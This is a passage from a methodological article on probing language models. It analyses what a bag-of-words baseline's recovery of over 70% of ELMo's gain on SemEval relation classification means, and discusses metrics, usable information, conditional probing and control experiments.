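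Tenney and colleagues don't explain why relation classification stands out. One likely reason is that the tasks differ in how many questions they include about each sentence. A bag of words is the same for every question about a sentence, so it can't separate their answers by itself. The table gives ELMo's gain on each task and the average number of questions per training sentence, calculated from the dataset sizes in the jiant guide.

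| Task | ELMo's gain | Questions per sentence | Share captured by the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classification | 22.1 | 1.0 | over 70% |
| Entity typing | 3.5 | 1.1 | 20–50%, depending on model |
| Reference in ordinary text | 8.7 | 1.8 | much smaller |
| Properties of participants (first dataset) | 4.7 | 2.0 | much smaller |
| Labelling phrases | 15.4 | 16.0 | much smaller |
| Grammatical links | 13.6 | 16.3 | much smaller |
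| Parts of speech | 6.3 | 17.9 | much smaller |

A sentence with 18 words requires 18 part-of-speech tags, and the bag is identical for all of them. It might help the probe recognize a question or a sentence from a financial report, but not determine whether "brand" is a noun in that sentence. In the SemEval data, by contrast, each sentence has one marked pair and one label, so a word like "caused" can directly indicate the label.

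This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the tasks with small shares have only about two questions per sentence. In those tasks, the questions themselves may be the reason. For example, the pronoun task includes the sentence "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". One question pairs "they" with "characters", and the correct answer is yes. The other pairs it with "audiences", and the correct answer is no. The sentence is the same in both questions, and the lexical baseline already includes the span, which is the only part that changes.

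The bag of words helped a great deal on one benchmark and very little on most of the others, which is easier to explain by what the sentences contain than by the extra input making the probe more powerful. The second explanation would be more plausible if the bag had captured 70% of the headroom on every benchmark.

### How the feature may have worked

The paper describes the added input only as "a bag-of-words feature". It doesn't give the augmented baseline's exact score, the vocabulary size, how the feature entered the probe, or how much the result varied between training runs. Nor does it specify whether b was a list of word counts or an average of word vectors. Both count as bags of words, and AllenNLP has a ready-made component for each.

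With counts, b has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. AllenNLP's *bag_of_word_counts_token_embedder* sets each entry to the number of times its word occurs, so most entries are zero. It can also compress the counts into a shorter vector or ignore words outside the vocabulary. The probe would have to learn what each entry means from the 6,851 training sentences. If "triggered" occurred in none of them, its entry would be useless at test time, even though the word is close in meaning to "caused".

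The alternative is to add up or average the words' own vectors, as AllenNLP's *boe_encoder* does:

b = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

Pretrained vectors for "triggered" and "caused" are likely to be similar, so a probe that had learned from one could respond to the other without seeing it in training. The drawback is that averaging the vectors dilutes each word. SemEval sentences average about 17 tokens, including punctuation, so "caused" would have a weight of about one seventeenth in a typical sentence.

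The choice of feature affects what the 70% consists of. A count feature draws only on the benchmark's training sentences, while an averaged feature also draws on what the word vectors learned during pretraining, which may include a good deal about which words have similar meanings. Part of the headroom recovered with an averaged feature would therefore come from pretraining, though only from the context-free part of it. Results with other classifiers also suggest that details matter. The bag-of-words support vector machine that Hashimoto and colleagues trained scored 76.5. That score is a macro F1 on the official measure, so it isn't directly comparable to ELMo's 77.8, but it is close enough to raise the question of how well a better-tuned augmented baseline would have scored.

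The paper used a toolkit called jiant, which began at the 2018 summer workshop where Tenney and colleagues did part of their research. Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues (2020), who describe the toolkit in *jiant*, list a bag-of-words model among the options for turning a sentence into a vector. They also mention "deep" bag-of-words models, which average the word vectors and pass the result through further layers. These options replace the contextual model, whereas the 2019 experiment added a bag of words to span vectors, so we can't tell from them how that feature worked.

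The guide to the experiments points to two preserved branches of the code. The branch ep_frozen_20190723 should reproduce the paper's experiments, and edgeprobe_frozen_feb2019 is an older, messier snapshot from the time of the final conference version. The guide explains how to run the standard experiments but lists no command for the bag-of-words run, so the code is the obvious place to look for the missing details. Anyone rerunning it will be using old software, since jiant's developers stopped maintaining the toolkit in October 2021 and had already moved on to a redesigned version.

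A rerun could also give the share for each relation, which the paper doesn't report. The toolkit includes a script that counts correct and incorrect decisions for each label, and the separate sigmoids make this analysis simple. The bag of words would probably help more with Cause-Effect, which has telltale verbs, than with Instrument-Agency. The 70% figure averages over such differences and gives more weight to the common relations.

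### A pair that the bag cannot separate

Whatever form the feature took, the augmented baseline must fail on pairs like the one about the panic and the shortage. A shorter pair, with "fire" and "smoke" as the spans, makes it possible to check this against the equations:

| Phrase | Cause | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the fire that caused the smoke | fire | Cause-Effect(e1,e2) |
| the fire that the smoke caused | smoke | Cause-Effect(e2,e1) |

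"Fire" comes before "smoke" in both phrases, so r₁, the vector for "fire", and r₂, the vector for "smoke", are the same. Both bags contain "the" twice, and "fire", "that", "caused" and "smoke" once each. Averaging the word vectors doesn't distinguish the phrases either, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. All the network's inputs are equal, so both phrases get the same 19 probabilities, whatever the probe has learned.

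If the training data contained the two phrases equally often, the penalty would be lowest when the probe gave each direction a probability of one half. If it then always predicted the same direction, it would get one phrase right and one wrong, for an F1 of 50. Because each direction has a separate sigmoid, the probe could also predict both directions every time. Its recall would then be 100 and its precision 50, for an F1 of 66.7, although it still couldn't distinguish the phrases. More training data or a larger network would not enable it to do so.

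Two sentences with the same bag can still give the augmented baseline different inputs, because it receives r₁ and r₂ separately. "Pressure has been caused by the water hammer burst" has the same words as the original burst sentence, but "pressure" is now the first span and "burst" the second. The correct label for both sentences is also the same, Cause-Effect(e2,e1), because both are passive and name the effect first. A probe that had learned to choose this direction whenever "been" and "by" accompany "caused" would label both correctly. The fire and smoke phrases are harder because the nouns keep their places while their roles change.

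ELMo's vectors differ between the two phrases. In "the fire that caused the smoke", the left-to-right network processes "caused" before it reaches "smoke". In "the fire that the smoke caused", the verb comes after "smoke" and can influence its vector only through the right-to-left network. The probe can use this difference, but it could succeed just by learning which side of "smoke" the verb is on, without any representation of who caused what.

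GPT computes each word's vector only from the words up to that point, so in "the fire that the smoke caused", neither noun's vector can contain any trace of "caused". The probe would get the same input from "the fire that the smoke obscured", which expresses no causal relation. The augmented baseline does have the verb, but it lacks word order, which the probe on GPT has up to "smoke".

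## What the share of the gain measures and what can distort it

The 70% share in Tenney and colleagues' result comes from three total scores. It doesn't show that the bag of words accounts for 70% of the sentences that ELMo gained, because two classifiers with similar totals can succeed on quite different sentences.

### Equal scores, different successes

Suppose a test has 100 sentences. The lexical baseline gets 56 right, the baseline with the bag gets 72, and the contextual model gets 78. These numbers are close to the 2019 figures. Compared with the baseline, adding the bag gets 16 more sentences right and the contextual model gets 22 more, so the share of the gain is 16/22, or 73%.

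Suppose also that neither addition loses any of the 56 sentences the baseline gets right, so all the gains come from the other 44. The 16 sentences gained by the bag could all be among the 22 gained by context, or none of them could be, since 16 and 22 add up to 38, which is less than 44. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about eight sentences (16 × 22/44).

| Sentences | Full overlap | Unrelated gains | No overlap |
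|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline already right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Gained with either addition | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Gained with the bag only | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Gained with context only | 6 | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong every time | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Share of headroom | 73% | 73% | 73% |

Only six of the contextual model's 22 extra successes need an explanation other than words if the overlap is full, but all 22 do if there is no overlap. The total scores alone don't show which column applies, but anyone who has the three sets of predictions can fill in this table.

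A quicker check is to remove the 72 sentences that the augmented baseline solves and score the contextual model on the other 28. It would get 21% of them right with full overlap, 50% with unrelated gains and 79% with no overlap. Before comparing models, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, similarly remove the test items that simple memorisation rules can solve. The remaining sentences are bound to be harder than average and to include a higher proportion of wrong labels, so a low score on them is weak evidence against a model.

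The rate at which two classifiers agree is a poor guide to overlap. Even in the last column, both are right on 56 sentences and both wrong on six, so they agree 62% of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the agreement to expect by chance from two classifiers with accuracies p and q, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For accuracies of 0.72 and 0.78, that is also 62%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency:

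κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From left to right, the three columns have a κ of 0.84, 0.42 and −0.01. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains that κ still depends partly on accuracy and that a mismatch between the two accuracies limits how high κ can go. Here the limit is 0.84, so the first column reaches the highest consistency these two accuracies allow.

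Some disagreement between classifiers is noise from training. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two copies of BERT-base that differed only in the random seed for this training gave different answers on 8% of the items, although their accuracies differed by 0.1%. The overlap between a bag-of-words classifier and ELMo should therefore be compared with the overlap between two runs of the same classifier.

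Zhong and colleagues averaged over many runs of each model to reduce this noise. Their largest model was about ten points more accurate than their smallest but did worse on at least 4% of the items. So assuming that nothing gets lost is probably too generous to ELMo.

### Usable information

Information theory can measure more exactly what context adds, but not with Shannon's standard measure. ELMo calculates its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more Shannon information about the label than the sentence does. By this measure, no language model adds anything, because the measure ignores whether a reader can use the information. An encrypted message, for example, contains as much Shannon information as the original but is useless to a reader without the key.

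Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, count only the information that a limited set of classifiers can extract. Let V be that set, for example all the probes of a certain size and design. Each classifier f in V takes an input X and gives every label a probability. The uncertainty that remains about the label Y is the lowest average penalty that any classifier in V can achieve:

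H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f\[X](Y)], over all f in V

A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 pays a penalty of one bit for that sentence. A probability of 1/4 costs two bits, and certainty costs nothing. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without any input, when a classifier can only go by how common each label is. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

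V has to include classifiers that ignore their input, which ensures that this difference is never negative. For the SemEval data, the frequencies of the ten labels, ignoring direction, give an H_V(Y) of about 3.3 bits, which is the most information any input could provide about the labels.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation. For example, decrypting a message increases it, and so does adding information about the word "caused" to the vector for "pressure".

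Bits also depend on the classifier's confidence, which has little effect on F1. If the probability of the correct label rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the loss on that sentence falls by almost a full bit, but F1 stays the same. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) saw the reverse when they trained four language models for too long. After ten passes through the data, usable information was at its lowest, while accuracy had barely dropped. The models had become less sure of correct labels well before they started choosing wrong ones. The share of headroom in bits could therefore be quite different from the share in F1.

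### Conditional probing

Most probing studies, including the 2019 one, train one probe on the contextual vectors and another on the baseline, then subtract the scores. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses an extreme case to show how this can mislead. A hypothetical representation encodes part of speech only for words like "brand" or "run", whose part of speech can't be determined from the word alone. Such words are a minority, so the representation would score below the baseline, even though it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

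Their solution is to give the probe both inputs. If B is the baseline and C the contextual representation, they measure

performance of [B, C] − performance of [B, 0]

where 0 is a list of zeros that fills the space. With performance in bits, this estimates the usable information that C adds to B:

I_V(C → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, C)

For relation classification, B would consist of the context-free span vectors (L) and the bag of words (W). The 2019 share, converted to bits, uses three probes:

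[H_V(Y|L) − H_V(Y|L, W)] / [H_V(Y|L) − H_V(Y|C)]

The information ELMo adds to the words is H_V(Y|L, W) − H_V(Y|L, W, C), and measuring it requires a fourth probe with both the bag and the contextual vectors. In the example with 100 sentences, this probe could separate the columns that the share can't. It would probably score about 78 with full overlap, because the contextual probe already classifies correctly every sentence that the bag-of-words probe does, but it could reach 94 with no overlap.

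Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo's two contextual layers on other properties, not on relation classification. They used the context-free layer as the baseline, and the table gives the information gained in bits.

| Property | Layer 1, separate probes | Layer 2, separate probes | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
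| Grammatical link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Type of name | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With separate probes, the upper layer looks clearly worse than the lower one at part of speech, but conditional probing halves the difference. The upper layer had lost some information about which word it was representing, which lowered its score in the separate comparison. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a later model related to BERT, where part-of-speech information from context lasted into much deeper layers than separate probes had suggested. For names and sentiment, conditional probing made little difference.

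ELMo beat the augmented baseline by a few points, but its two span vectors may have lost many of the words in the bag, and every such loss counts against ELMo in the comparison. With ideal probes and scores in bits, this margin could understate but not overstate what ELMo's vectors would add to a classifier that already had the words.

Conditional gains can also mislead when compared across datasets, as Garg (2026) shows in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on noisier data. The conditional gain, measured as a proportion of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a linear probe could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The networks recovered about 95% of the available gain both times, although the drop in conditional gain alone would suggest that they had failed on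 the noisier data. Ratios are therefore useful for comparing datasets, provided that the scores behind them are also reported.

### What the recovered part and the remainder contain

It is tempting to call the recovered 70% "key words" and the rest "reasoning", but both parts are mixtures.

Some of the remainder probably comes from vocabulary, because ELMo learned about words from a large collection of news text rather than from about 6,900 labelled sentences. Suppose four of the six sentences in the example's first column contain a rare causal verb, such as "engendered", that never occurs in the training data. A bag of words with a good list of synonyms would also classify those four correctly, which would give it a score of 76 and a share of 91%. ELMo's success on them would therefore reflect its larger vocabulary and would not show that it analyses sentences better.

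The theory of usable information also suggests that small training sets are a problem. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the error in estimating usable information, and this bound typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. The bound is looser for more complex sets of classifiers, such as those with a separate input for each of several thousand words. Training both probes on a quarter, a half and all of the data would show whether the bag-of-words share was still rising, as the learning curves of the 2010 systems suggest it might be.

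The recovered part of the gain may include much more than the effect of single words. If the bag enters the same network as the two noun vectors, the network can learn that "with" suggests Instrument-Agency when one noun is "accomplice" and Component-Whole when one is "wheel". A linear classifier can't learn such combinations because it gives each word and each number in the noun vectors a fixed weight and adds up the results. Running one on the same inputs would give a rough idea of how much the combinations contribute.

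The bag also gives the baseline its first information from outside the two spans, so it may help for reasons that have little to do with key words. For instance, "patient" and "surgeon" elsewhere in the sentence could show what sort of "operation" is meant. One could test this by splitting the bag into a short list of key words and everything else. If the short list recovered nearly all of the gain and the other words very little, "key words" would be the right description. If each recovered about half, the evidence would be spread across the sentence.

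In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The tweets contained 0.649 bits of information about the label that a small language model could use, and a list of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits, or 87% of it. Whether the list is enough by itself depends on how large a remainder one ignores. Zhang and colleagues note that their test for information beyond the list passes with a threshold of 0.01 bits but fails with one of 0.1.

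### How other choices change the share

The share depends on the metric, even when every prediction stays the same. Suppose that 80 of the 100 sentences express a common relation and 20 a rare one, and that the bag helps only with the common one:

| Classifier | Common relation (of 80) | Rare relation (of 20) | Overall accuracy | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 50 | 6 | 56% | 46.3% |
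| With the bag | 66 | 6 | 72% | 56.3% |
| Contextual model | 66 | 12 | 78% | 71.3% |
| Share of headroom | | | 73% | 40% |

Tenney and colleagues report micro F1, which is similar to overall accuracy, while the official SemEval score gives each relation equal weight, as the last column does. The share could therefore have been much lower under the official score, or higher if the bag of words helped most with the rarer relations.

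The share also depends on the choice of baseline and contextual model. If the bag-of-words model scores 72 and the contextual model 78, a baseline of 51, the lowest in 2019, gives a share of 78%, and one of 58, the highest, gives 70%. Replacing the contextual model with one that scores 82, about as well as BERT-large, reduces the original 73% to 62%, even though the bag of words is as informative as before, so a falling share may only mean that language models have improved.

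Garg gives a real example of how much the baseline can matter, from a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The share here is the fraction of the gap between a simple baseline and a perfect score that a probe on the network closes. For one probe of the board state, the share was 72% when the baseline was a sparse summary of the moves, but 45% when the baseline also included which player had placed each disc. For another probe, which classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, the share fell only from 96% to 92%. A result that changes this little with a better baseline is much more convincing.

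The order in which features are added also changes their apparent contribution. The bag adds 16 of the 22 points when it comes first. But if grammatical information alone would raise the baseline from 56 to 70, and the two together reach 78, then adding the bag second would contribute only eight points, and its share would drop to 36%. Hashimoto and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data, since the two nouns scored 61.8 alone but added only about 11 points to the score of the words between them.

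Either order is valid, because the two sources can contain the same information. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between a sufficient feature, to which the rest of the input adds nothing, and an exclusive one, whose information exists nowhere else. A bag of words might be sufficient for most Cause-Effect sentences without being exclusive, if the grammar and the two nouns give the same answer.

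Small gains make the share unreliable. If each of the three scores varies independently between training runs with a standard deviation of d, the standard deviation of the share s is approximately

(d / headroom) × √(1 + s² + (1 − s)²)

If d is one point, the headroom is 22 points and the share is 73%, the standard deviation of the share is about six percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. For a gain of only 3.5 points, as ELMo achieved on entity typing, the standard deviation would be about 36 percentage points, so the share would mean very little.

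Garg had this problem with probes that predict the age, gender, education or social status of a chatbot's users from the model's internal activity. Classifiers given only the conversation text were already 92% to 98% accurate. A probe two points more accurate than the text-only classifier had a share of 27%, and one about four points less accurate had a share of −117%. Garg disregards these percentages and compares the accuracies directly.

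### What to report

A paper should first report the scores of the lexical baseline, the baseline with the bag, the contextual model, and the contextual model with the bag, all produced by the same code. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that the language model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on a set of exam questions with one testing program and 48.8 with another. A difference that large would obscure ELMo's remaining lead over the bag of words.

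Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the results and, if no single baseline is obviously right, reporting a series of increasingly informative ones. For this benchmark, the series could start with the two nouns, then add a list of key words, then the full bag of words, and finally pretrained vectors for those words.

Each probe needs several training runs to show how much its scores vary by chance. The choice of test sentences adds separate uncertainty, which researchers can estimate by bootstrapping. Perhaps a thousand times, they draw 2,717 sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate all the scores and the share. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. In each repetition, researchers should score every probe on the same draw, because an easy set of sentences raises all the scores together.

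The share should come with a table of which probes solve which sentences, preferably with κ and an interval. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. The SemEval test set is almost seven times as large, which should reduce the width to about 0.08, narrow enough to distinguish the three columns in the first table.

Publishing the individual predictions would let other researchers make such comparisons themselves. Zhong and colleagues recommend this, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that it should be normal practice, because every benchmark run already produces these data, which researchers routinely discard. *Every Eval Ever* provides a common file format for the data.

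The probabilities are worth publishing along with the predicted labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues use them to calculate how many bits an input contributes to a single example. The same calculation for the bag-of-words question is

log₂ P(correct label, with the bag and context) − log₂ P(correct label, with the bag only)

Context helps most on sentences with high values, so these are the best ones to read for evidence of what ELMo adds. Sentences with very low values are also worth reading, because Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-valued examples in their own datasets were mislabeled.

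The report should also include results for each relation. Instrument-Agency makes up about 6% of the data, or roughly 170 test sentences if the split was proportional. With that many sentences and an accuracy of 60%, the confidence interval for a single score is about seven points either way. A share calculated from three such scores could be far off, so for the smaller relations it is better to report how many sentences each probe got right rather than the share.

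## Controls for other explanations: nearby words, word order, entity names and memorised pairs

A bag-of-words baseline uses all the words in the sentence together. Even when it recovers most of a contextual model's gain, it can't show whether the useful words are close to the two nouns, how much a better classifier could learn from the nouns, or how much word order would add. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers tested these possibilities with other controls, mostly on models of the ELMo and BERT generation.

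### Nearby words

Tenney and colleagues also tried giving the lexical baseline only the words next to each noun. The probe normally begins by projecting each word's vector separately. They replaced this step with a convolution, which combines a word's vector with those of its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, its simplest form is:

uᵢ = A₋₁vᵢ₋₁ + A₀vᵢ + A₁vᵢ₊₁ + b

The vectors are still context-free, but each position has its own matrix, so "caused" just before a noun has a different effect from "caused" just after it. A wider version uses two neighbours on each side.

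Averaged over all the tasks, a convolution that included one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the baseline and ELMo, and one that included two closed 79%. The "more than 70%" for the bag of words applies to relation classification alone. The convolution did best on grammatical tasks, where the bag of words recovered little, and with two neighbours on each side it matched ELMo at labelling phrases. It fell further behind ELMo on tasks such as resolving references, so the averages are a poor guide to how much nearby words help with relation classification.

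In the burst sentence, "caused" is three words from "burst" and four from "pressure", so the bag of words includes it but even the wider convolution misses it. "The fire that caused the smoke" and "the fire that the smoke caused" have the same bag of words, but one neighbour on each side is enough to tell them apart, because "caused" directly follows "smoke" only in the second. A baseline with both additions would be stronger than one with either alone, and any lead ELMo kept over it would be better evidence of grammatical or long-range information.

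Tenney and colleagues tested for long-range information by comparing how well models named the grammatical link between two words at different distances. ELMo's score was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the convolutional model's score dropped quickly with distance. The same analysis on the SemEval sentences would show whether ELMo's remaining lead over the bag of words comes mainly from sentences where the two nouns are far apart.

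### Random weights

Some of ELMo's gain could come from its architecture. Even before training, a recurrent network mixes each word's vector with those of the words around it, so the vector for "pressure" can contain a little information about "caused". To measure this effect, Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained context-free layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. These matrices largely preserve the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so they don't wipe out the information.

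The random version of ELMo clearly beat the lexical baseline, but on average the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement. This is evidence that pretraining matters, but it doesn't show what ELMo learned from it. A trained network might do better than a random one because it represents who caused what, or just because it preserves the word "caused" more faithfully.

### Memorised pairs

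If the same two nouns appear in both the training and test data, a probe may be able to recall the label without using the context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra counted the test items whose spans also occur in the training data with only one label. These made up 98.1% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset but only 3.35% in the SemEval data, or about 91 of the 2,717 sentences, because the same two nouns rarely appear together twice.

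Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. The table shows accuracy with a small neural probe. The scores before removal are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

| Task | Encoder | All test items | Recallable items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | BERT | 97.3 | 83.0 |
| Parts of speech | Random | 79.9 | 28.0 |
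| SemEval relations | BERT | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| SemEval relations | Random | 26.1 | 26.0 |

Recall explains most of the random network's apparently good score on parts of speech. But removing the recallable items changes almost nothing for relations, where BERT keeps a lead of 39 points, so recall of exact pairs can't explain its advantage on this benchmark. A linear probe gives BERT a similar lead, 55.1 against 22.4.

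Key words can still explain a probe's correct answers after memorised pairs are filtered out of the test, because the filter checks only the two nouns. Suppose the training data contain "The infection caused a fever" and the test data contain "The leak caused a fire". "Leak" and "fire" are a new pair, so the second sentence stays in the test, but a probe can still classify it by using "caused". The filter also keeps pairs that are similar to training pairs, so a probe that has learned from honey in a jar may guess correctly about honey in a bottle.

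The 39-point lead also overstates what context contributes, because the random copy of BERT has random context-free word vectors too, whereas the random version of ELMo kept its trained ones. Tenney and colleagues' probes had already scored between 51 and 58 using only the nouns' trained context-free vectors.

BERT's score of 65 is low compared with the 78 to 82 that BERT-base reached in 2019. One likely reason is that Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two nouns instead of joining them end to end. Averaging makes it harder for the probe to detect which noun came first, and all the labels except Other depend on that.

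### The nouns without the sentence, and the sentence without the nouns

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, measured how much a stronger model can do with the nouns alone. They trained all of BERT on the task instead of freezing it, once on each of three kinds of input: the full sentence with the spans marked, the sentence with both spans replaced by placeholders (context-only), and the spans with everything else deleted (names-only).

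TACRED, one of several benchmarks used, has 106,264 examples. Its relations concern people and organisations, for instance where someone was born or who founded a company. The table gives micro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Full sentence | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 6,507 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 67.7 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
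| TACRED, a tenth of the data | about 6,800 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.3 |

On the SemEval data, BERT scores 67.7 when it sees only the nouns and 79.8 when it sees only the context, with the nouns hidden. If we treat these scores as accuracies, they add up to 147.5, so BERT must label at least 47% of the test sentences correctly from either source alone.

The names-only score is about ten points above the best lexical baseline of 2019, although both classifiers see only the two nouns. Training all of BERT lets it adapt its representations to the task, and it can compare the nouns in every layer. If the 2019 baseline had scored 67.7, ELMo's headroom would have been about 10 points instead of 22. This comparison is rough, because training ELMo on the task would probably have raised its score too. Still, some of the 2019 headroom may have arisen because the probe used the nouns poorly.

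Much of what a model can infer from the nouns comes from word meanings learned in pretraining. Zhang, Qi and Manning (2018), in *Graph Convolution over Pruned Dependency Trees Improves Relation Extraction*, reduced every SemEval sentence to its two nouns joined by "and". A recurrent network trained on these phrases scored 65.1 on the development data with pretrained GloVe vectors and 47.9 without them. Vectors that place "jar" near "bottle" let a classifier apply what it has learned about one word to the other.

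A names-only score means something different on TACRED than on SemEval. SemEval's spans are common nouns, and a classifier can infer from a word like "bottle" what kind of thing it refers to. Many of TACRED's spans are proper names, which a model can also associate with a label spuriously. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT predicted that she lived there, probably because "Washington" occurred in the training data only with the label for a person's state of residence.

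Peng and colleagues separated these two kinds of information by replacing the names in TACRED with their types, such as person or date. BERT scored 68.6 with the types and 68.3 with the original names, so it needs little from a name beyond its type. With the types but no context, it scored only 27.7.

SemEval has no type labels to replace the nouns, so hiding a noun also hides what kind of thing it is. Hiding "bottle", for example, removes part of what makes a relation Content-Container. Zhang, Qi and Manning found that hiding the nouns lowered their best model's score from 84.8 to 76.5. Using the nouns is therefore not a mistake on this benchmark, but a correct answer may reflect knowledge about bottles more than anything in the sentence.

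A model can also rely on the entity names when the context would have been enough. Peng and colleagues sampled TACRED sentences that BERT labelled correctly with the full input but not with the context alone. In 42% of them, the context still expressed the relation clearly. In 31%, a person couldn't have identified the relation from the context either, and in 27% the context was ambiguous, for instance between a country and a state.

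Zhang, Qi and Manning's experiments support the same conclusion. A network trained on complete sentences scored 62.4 when the nouns were hidden in the SemEval development data. The same kind of network scored 74.7 when the nouns were also hidden during training. The context contained enough information for the higher score, but the first network had not learned to use all of it.

Whether entity names or context looks more important depends partly on the amount of training data. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) describes an earlier test in which names alone sometimes beat text with the names hidden. In Peng and colleagues' results on TACRED, names alone score 22.0 and context alone 16.7 with 1% of the training data. With all the data, context alone is ahead by more than ten points.

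The context-only score can't replace the bag-of-words control, because BERT still receives the words in order. BERT's score of 79.8 on the SemEval data could come from words such as "caused", from the grammar around them, or from both.

### Models trained on the whole sentence

In *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) trained relation classifiers of several designs on SemEval and TACRED, froze them, and used probes to test whether each classifier's representation of a sentence contained information about 14 properties. These included the depth of the grammatical path between the two spans, sorted into a few categories. They also included a bag of embeddings, which adds up the word vectors.

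| Classifier | SemEval F1 | TACRED F1 | Path depth, SemEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | – | – | 67.2 |
| Bag of embeddings | 55.7 | 39.4 | 69.8 |
| Convolutional network | 80.2 | 55.9 | 72.1 |
| Graph network, given the grammar | 79.6 | 57.4 | 80.3 |
| Self-attention | 80.2 | 57.6 | 67.9 |
| Self-attention with BERT vectors | 85.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |

The bag of embeddings scores surprisingly low on SemEval, more than 20 points below the bag-of-words support vector machine that Hashimoto and colleagues trained. Its score happens to equal that of ELMo's lexical baseline. It probably scores so low because the sum mixes the two nouns with all the other words, so the classifier has no information about which words are the spans. The augmented baseline of 2019 received the nouns separately, so the low score of this cruder bag doesn't contradict the 70% result.

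The bag of embeddings may not be a pure bag of words. Alt and colleagues gave their networks each word's distance from the relation's two arguments, and the bag of embeddings probably had these distances too. A probe on it correctly predicted which argument came first in 97.3% of TACRED sentences, which the words alone could hardly reveal. Always giving the more common answer would be correct for 54.7%.

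The convolutional network, which reads the whole sentence but has no contextual vectors, scores 80.2. Adding ELMo's vectors raises this to 84.4, a gain of 4.2 points. In 2019, ELMo gained 22 points over a baseline that couldn't see the rest of the sentence. The scores use different versions of F1, but the contrast suggests that most of those 22 points came from access to the rest of the sentence, which a modest network can learn to use from a few thousand labelled examples.

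A model can also score well on relation classification with little grammatical information that a probe can find. The self-attention network does as well on SemEval as the network given the grammar, yet a probe on it predicts path depth barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Adding BERT's vectors improves its relation score by more than five points without improving the prediction of path depth. Alt and colleagues suggest that self-attention may encode "deeper" linguistic information that their probes don't cover. It could also rely more on words and less on grammar, and these results are consistent with either explanation.

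Wrong labels can make a bag-of-words model look closer to other models than it is. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) corrected some of the labels in TACRED and scored the same kinds of model again. The bag of embeddings improved from 39.4 to 42.4 and the convolutional network from 55.9 to 64.1, so the gap between them grew from 16.5 points to 21.7. SemEval also has some doubtful labels, and correcting them could change its bag-of-words share.

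### Shuffled sentences

A bag of words removes word order by using a simpler classifier. Shuffling the input words lets researchers test the same model with and without word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT and two related models on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They took examples that a model had labelled correctly, randomly shuffled the words of one sentence, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

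| Task | Still correct after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Does this text answer the question? | 89.4% |
| Is this review positive? | 84.0% |
| Do these sentences mean the same? | 83.9% |
| Are these questions duplicates? | 83.2% |
| Does this statement follow from the text? | 75.7% |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 50.7% |

Guessing would give 50% on each task, so only the grammar task clearly depends on order throughout. But a model that answers correctly after shuffling may still use order when it is available. People can often work out the original meaning of a jumbled sentence, and a language model may be able to as well.

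In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order, then fine-tuned them on ordinary sentences for each task. On average, accuracy was only 3.3 points lower than after normal pretraining. They concluded that much of the benefit of pretraining comes from learning which words occur together.

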